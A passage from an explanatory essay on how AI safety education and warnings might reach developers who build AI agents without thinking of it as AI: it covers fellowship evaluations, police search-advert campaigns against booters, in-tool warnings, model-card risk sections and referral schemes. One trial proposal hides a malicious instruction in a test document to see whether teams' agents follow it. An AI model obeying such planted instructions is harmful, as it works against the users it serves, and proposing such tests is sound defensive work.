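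Thomas-Walters was struck that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. They might well have entered safety research anyway. MATS replied that its main aim is to get talented people into the field faster, and that some organisations would not exist without it. That could be valuable even if most fellows would have entered the field eventually. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, also argues that such programmes have had large effects, citing the funder's own surveys and conversations with people in the field.

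A better method is to look people up instead of waiting for them to reply. Holton and Yagudin, in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, researched the careers of 101 participants in the camp, where volunteers work on safety projects. They still had to judge who would have succeeded without the camp, and warned that it attracts people already interested in AI safety. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and the directors of the firm that carried it out were camp alumni.

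### Training people who then build AI

A fellowship that teaches people how advanced AI works also makes them more employable at the companies that build it. In MATS's 2024 survey, only one of 72 respondents (1.4%) said they were working on AI capabilities. MATS later listed three alumni in this category. Two of them worked on pre-training at Anthropic, and one of those two was also doing alignment research.

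Those numbers are small, but people who have left safety for better-paid jobs building AI may be less likely to answer a survey about their safety careers. If 10% of the people who did not reply had made that move, the true share would be about 6%. BlueDot credits its 2022 course with changing the careers of about the same share of participants, though the two programmes are different.

Job titles also show only part of the effect. A safety researcher at a leading laboratory may make its models both easier to control and easier to sell. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, one commenter noted that experts still disagree about whether training models on human feedback, which many safety researchers worked on, has been good or bad for safety.

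### People who would never apply

None of these figures measure the effect of a course on developers who would never apply for one. The IBM developers and the deepfake programmers had other jobs to do, and most accidental builders have no reason to look for such a course.

The programmes also track careers, which is the wrong measure for ordinary developers. Suppose an engineer takes a BlueDot course, goes back to an ordinary software company and stops giving agents access to customers' accounts. Targeted education is supposed to achieve this, but a survey of careers would count the engineer among the 63% who did not go into AI safety. The courses may therefore be doing more good among ordinary developers than the figures suggest, but they may also be doing none.

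### What a convincing trial would measure

For fellowships, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be almost equally able, so any later difference would probably be due to the programme. The programmes already have the application scores, and most of the careers are public on LinkedIn. She suggests counting how many people in each group work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The study should also count how many work on making AI more capable.

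Some cohorts have as few as 12 people, so several programmes would have to combine their data. Another problem, according to someone who had worked with ML4Good, is that the best three participants may achieve more than the other 12 put together, and this comparison doesn't measure the effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She may be right, but only a lottery among strong applicants would settle it. MATS objects that its mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and that AGI may be only a few years away.

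A trial for ordinary developers should examine what they build. Researchers could randomly choose whole teams, rather than individuals, to invite to a course, because teammates share code. Six months later, assessors who don't know which teams were invited could check whether each team's agents ask before deleting files, keep a record of their actions and have access only to what they need. They could also hide a malicious instruction in a test document and see whether the agents follow it. They should record how much work each team gives its agents, because developers who feel safer may trust an agent with more.

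Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 30% of developers restrict their agents properly without any teaching, and a course raises this to 50% among those who take it. If everyone invited took the course, researchers would need about 190 developers for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and more if teammates behaved alike. But if only one in five accepted the invitation, the share of invited developers who restrict their agents properly would rise only from 30% to 34%, and the trial would need more than 4,000 people. Few courses could recruit that many, but a company with a popular coding tool could reach them by showing the lesson inside the tool.

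## Can a warning reach builders nobody has identified?

A campaigner can warn would-be builders without a list of them if the warning appears in the services they use. A developer who types a question into a search engine, writes instructions for a model or downloads one from a public site reveals what they are working on. Whoever runs that service can show the warning without knowing the developer's name.

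### Adverts for people who search

The police have tested something similar. Booters are websites that charge customers, typically $10 to $20 a month, to knock other people's websites or internet connections offline by flooding them with traffic. The customers are often young people who play video games, and the police rarely know who they are. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) used Google adverts to warn young people in Britain who searched for booter-related terms that such attacks are illegal.

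*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) checked whether attacks fell. Its data came from honeypots, computers that pose as the servers booters exploit and record each attack's target. Attacks on British targets rose throughout 2017, but the rise stopped when the adverts began. With each country's attacks set to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign. In the United States, where the adverts were not shown, the slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8 over the same period. British attacks began to grow again a few months after the campaign ended.

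Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly kept newcomers out. People who used booters commonly believed the attacks did little harm and were practically legal. The adverts contradicted this just as newcomers were looking for a booter. These newcomers resemble accidental builders in one way, since they did not think they were doing anything serious.

Later campaigns were less successful. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven that police ran in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. It compared the change in attacks on each country with the change in similar countries that had no adverts, such as France and Germany. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal but rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns.

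Neither of those results would still be significant after a correction for testing seven campaigns. But the study could easily have missed a real effect. The Swedish estimate, for example, is consistent with anything from about 30% fewer attacks to about 55% more. The honeypots also record the target's location, not the attacker's. In records from one booter, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, so even adverts that stopped every Dutch customer might only have halved those attacks.

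Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the British result was partly due to police visits to suspected customers' homes during the same months. If they are right, the adverts are a poor model for reaching unidentified builders, because the police can only visit people they have identified.

The adverts probably reached some people with criminal intent, according to *Interest in booter services and distributed denial of service attacks*, which examined the searches behind two Dutch campaigns. But few people clicked. In January 2018 the NCA's adverts appeared about 12,700 times and received 517 clicks, or 4%. By 2020 the agency was also advertising to people who searched for trojans, which are malicious programs disguised as harmless ones, according to Krebs on Security (2020). That year its adverts appeared 5.32 million times in just over two weeks, and about 1% led to a click.

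The wording of a warning has some effect on how often people click on it. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon found that Dutch users clicked more often on social messages, such as one about spoiling games for your friends, than on threats of punishment. Nobody knows whether the messages that get more clicks also prevent more attacks.

### Why AI is a harder case

Someone who searches for a booter probably wants to attack somebody. An accidental builder might look up how to give an agent access to their files, but many harmless developers look that up too.

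The police could also truthfully say that the attacks were a crime. Building an AI agent is legal, so an advertiser would have to persuade people by describing the danger in a line or two. The advertiser would probably do better to offer something useful, such as instructions for making an agent ask before it deletes anything.

An advert can say very little, and few people would read the page it links to. If half of all would-be builders made a relevant search, and 4% of those clicked the advert, a course advertised this way would reach 2% of would-be builders.

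The advertiser would also struggle to tell whether the campaign was working. Researchers can count attacks with honeypots, but nobody counts unsafe attempts to build AI. Any effect might also be temporary. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that when police closed many booters in December 2022, attacks fell by 20–40% but recovered in about six weeks. A second round of closures in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect. If closing the sites works only briefly, an advertiser should expect to keep paying for ads.

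### Warnings inside the tool

A point-of-work prompt is a safety message that appears in a developer's tool while they are using it. It can reach people who would never search for safety advice. While designing such a tool, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (*Farsight*, 2024) interviewed ten Google employees who were experimenting with AI applications. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of the six normally thought about possible harms while writing instructions for a model.

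Farsight works from these instructions, which turn a general language model into, say, a translator or a therapy chatbot. It compares them with news reports in a database of AI incidents and displays the closest matches. A language model also suggests how people might use or misuse the application, who would be affected, and what harm each use could do. The developer first sees only a small alert symbol, and clicking it opens a sidebar with the articles and suggestions. The full version adds a diagram where developers can edit the suggestions and add their own, while Farsight Lite has only the symbol and sidebar.

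Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 42 people at Google. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, harms that a program for summarising emails could cause. They then used Farsight, Farsight Lite or a document of existing guidance to think about a program that detects abusive text. Finally, they listed harms from a program for summarising articles, again without help.

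On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms the second time, and people who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the document listed 0.14 fewer. Farsight Lite, the simpler version, did at least as well as the full one, and its symbol and sidebar are easier to add to a popular tool.

The longer lists may not have been better. Seven raters judged how likely and how severe each harm was, and found no significant change in either. But the raters barely agreed with one another, so they could easily have missed an improvement. Many participants did shift their attention from how the program might malfunction toward who would use it and for what.

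### Did anyone build anything differently?

Wang and colleagues did not check whether the developers changed their products when they went back to their own work. The researchers chose the applications and gave the final test immediately after the training. Some participants suggested precautions without being asked, such as having a person review the program's decisions, and one said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth building.

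The tested version gave no advice on preventing the harms it listed. One participant said the list made them anxious because they could do little about it. Another worried that people have a limited "empathy quota", which such warnings could use up. Hospitals have a similar problem called alarm fatigue, in which staff start to ignore alarms because most require no action. If a developer sees one warning every working day and one in 1,000 matters, they will see one that matters about every four years.

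Wang and colleagues later added links to safety resources, and they recommend prioritizing warnings that people can act on. That would help, but the IBM developers already knew about many of their agents' risks and mostly complained about the work of reducing them. A good warning would therefore come with an offer to do some of that work. For example, when a developer gives an agent permission to change its own code, the tool could offer to run the agent in an isolated copy of the system.

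This would reach accidental builders at the moment they do something dangerous. Farsight itself would probably miss that moment because it examines the description of an application, not the permissions an agent has. Somebody would have to build and test a different tool.

### Risk sections that few people write

Developers who publish a model can include a model card, a document that is supposed to cover the model's uses, limitations and risks. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined the 450,000 cards that were on Hugging Face in July 2024. They found that 64,000 of them, or 14%, discussed risks, and 96% of those had copied the text from a set of 2,672 cards. Since the site had about 750,000 models, roughly one in 280 came with an original account of its risks. Copying is sometimes reasonable, because a slightly altered model may have the same risks as the original,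 but copied text doesn't show that the developer thought about those risks.

Newer counts are not much better. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to examine 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and found documented limitations for 17% of them and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. We can't tell from these figures whether documentation has improved since 2024, because the sample leaves out unpopular models and the tool may miss risks that a developer described in ordinary prose.

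The most popular models have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. But *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that they frequently mentioned safety evaluations and limitations yet rarely described them in depth.

RiskRAG is a program that drafts the missing section. It searches the 2,672 original cards and 649 reports of real incidents for risks relevant to a particular model, arranges them by how people might use the model, and suggests a precaution for each. Of 50 developers who had to argue for using a model to help with hiring, 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to an ordinary card. In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a task in the media industry. With RiskRAG's reports, they gave better reasons for their choice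 and chose more cautiously.

Choosing a model is closer to real behaviour than listing harms, though nobody in the study faced the consequences of their choice. RiskRAG also covers only risks that somebody has already described or that have caused an incident, so it is unlikely to warn anyone about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Developers who can produce a risk section by pressing a button may also think about it no more than those who copied theirs.

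### Referral by other developers

Public-health workers often need to reach people who don't appear on any list, such as people who inject drugs. In 1997 the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn described a method for this called respondent-driven sampling. Researchers start with a few people they already know, pay them for taking part, and give each a few coupons to pass on to others like them. When someone comes in with a coupon, the researchers pay the person who passed it on, and the new arrival gets coupons too. The limit on coupons prevents a few people with many friends from doing most of the recruiting.

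A safety course could do the same with developers, perhaps with free computing time as the reward. If ten developers each recruited two others, and everyone who joined did likewise, the course would reach 1,270 people after six rounds of recruiting. But if every two people brought in only one more on average, it would reach about 20 people before recruiting stopped.

Referral works best when people know who else belongs to the group, as people who inject drugs usually do. Accidental builders don't know they are building AI, so the organizers of a course can't ask them to bring other accidental builders. The organizers could ask them to bring anyone they know who runs AI agents, since most of them could identify such people. The method would still miss people who work alone, and it could attract people who want the computing time but have little interest in safety.

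Warnings could also go through teachers, who already have lists of their students. A lecturer could have every student in a programming course build a small agent in a closed environment, give it too many permissions, and see what goes wrong. This would reach people before they have a product to protect, but it would miss those who teach themselves.

### Model hosts and coding assistants

Model hosts such as Hugging Face deal with developers that no campaigner could identify. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) counted just over three million public models on Hugging Face in early September 2026, of which 66% had a card. Cards are optional for models, but Hugging Face requires one before it will run a hosted application, and 99.5% of those applications have one.

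A host can therefore get nearly everyone to supply a document, but getting them to think about what they write is harder. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues checked only whether each card existed, and a card may contain little besides technical settings. If Hugging Face required a risk section for every model, many developers would probably copy one, as many already do.

A law may have even less effect on what developers write. The EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those who don't. Yet Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found only about 1,500 items that mentioned the Act among more than four million cards, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. Many developers have no duties under it, and others may comply without naming it. The cards that did mention it mostly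 covered who was responsible for complying, which was sometimes the user, and included little about how to comply. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want hosts to provide automated checks and templates.

Hosts could begin with the most popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card, but most came with standard licences and no rules about how people may use them. A host could write a good warning for each of these 500 models and show it to everyone who downloads that model, without waiting for three million developers to write their own.

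The Dutch National Police buy their warning adverts from Google, but Theo van der Plas, who directs their cybercrime programme, has argued that Google should warn its users itself because it earns so much from its search engine. An intermediary can show a warning to its own users almost for free, while an outsider has to buy the space. The intermediary can also refuse to run an outsider's adverts. Google ended the Norwegian police's campaign early because it thought the adverts broke its rules.

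AI coding assistants may be the best-placed intermediaries because they work on the code itself. Many already ask for permission before they run certain commands, mainly to protect the user's computer. When a developer is building an agent with unrestricted internet access, an assistant could also explain in a sentence why this is risky and write the code to restrict it. But developers who find the warnings annoying can switch to another assistant, and those who run an open-weight model on their own computer can remove them. The companies that make assistants compete for developers, so each has a reason to warn them less than its rivals do.

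### Safety that builders want anyway

All of these methods still require persuading the builder to do something. Turchin and colleagues suggest avoiding this by offering builders a safety method that also makes their system work better. Someone who builds a powerful AI presumably wants it to pursue the goals they give it and not to harm them. A proven way to achieve this would save them the work of inventing one, so even a builder who had never worried about existential risk would have a selfish reason to adopt it.

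Training models on human feedback is a partial precedent. Companies adopted it widely because it made their models more useful, and nobody had to frighten them into it. The drawback is that making AI more useful also encourages people to build more of it.

A similar safeguard for agents, one that didn't make them perform worse, would remove one of the IBM developers' main objections. For example, a reliable way to undo everything an agent has done would protect users and let developers give the agent more freedom. But developers might then give it too much freedom. If the safeguard halves the chance of an accident on each task, but developers give the agent three times as many tasks, accidents rise by 50%.

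Such a method does not stop a builder with harmful aims. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that its user could still give the AI a dangerous, selfish goal. The method could even make that builder more dangerous, because an AI that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a criminal than one that often misunderstands them. If Yudkowsky was right that most of the danger comes from accidents, that added risk may be acceptable.

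A bigger problem is that nobody yet has a proven method for the most advanced systems. Builders may also use a method without understanding when it fails. Yudkowsky demands that researchers understand the problem well enough to write their own guidelines. That is too strict for an ordinary safeguard such as an undo button, which people can use without knowing how it works, but it could well be right for an AI more capable than any the method has been tested on.

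### How the four approaches compare

| Approach | Whom it reaches | Cost | Evidence | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search adverts | People who search for the chosen terms | Low, but continuous | One apparent success in Britain, then mixed results in six countries | Accidental builders search for the same things as everyone else |
| Point-of-work prompts | Users of the tools that include them | Low per user once somebody has built them | Developers list more harms and choose models more cautiously, but nobody has measured their products | Developers learn to ignore them |
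| Intermediaries | Friends of participants, students, and users of a host or assistant | Low for hosts and assistants, higher for teaching and referral | Required cards get written, but nobody has tested whether they make AI safer | People work alone, copy the text or switch to another service |
| Ready-made methods | Anyone who wants a better product | High to invent, low to copy | Companies have adopted a method that made models more useful, with disputed effects on safety | Builders with harmful aims benefit too, and no proven method exists for the most advanced AI |

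The approaches work better together. A coding assistant that switches on a useful safeguard by default combines the last three, and the developer has to do nothing. Suppose 60% of the 1,000 would-be builders use such an assistant, and the safeguard prevents 90% of their unsafe attempts. If each builder would otherwise have a 0.1% chance of making an unsafe attempt, the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 37%. If each would otherwise have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is still about 99%. These figures assume that people who avoid the assistant are no more reckless than those who use it, but some will have avoided it because they did not want the safeguard.
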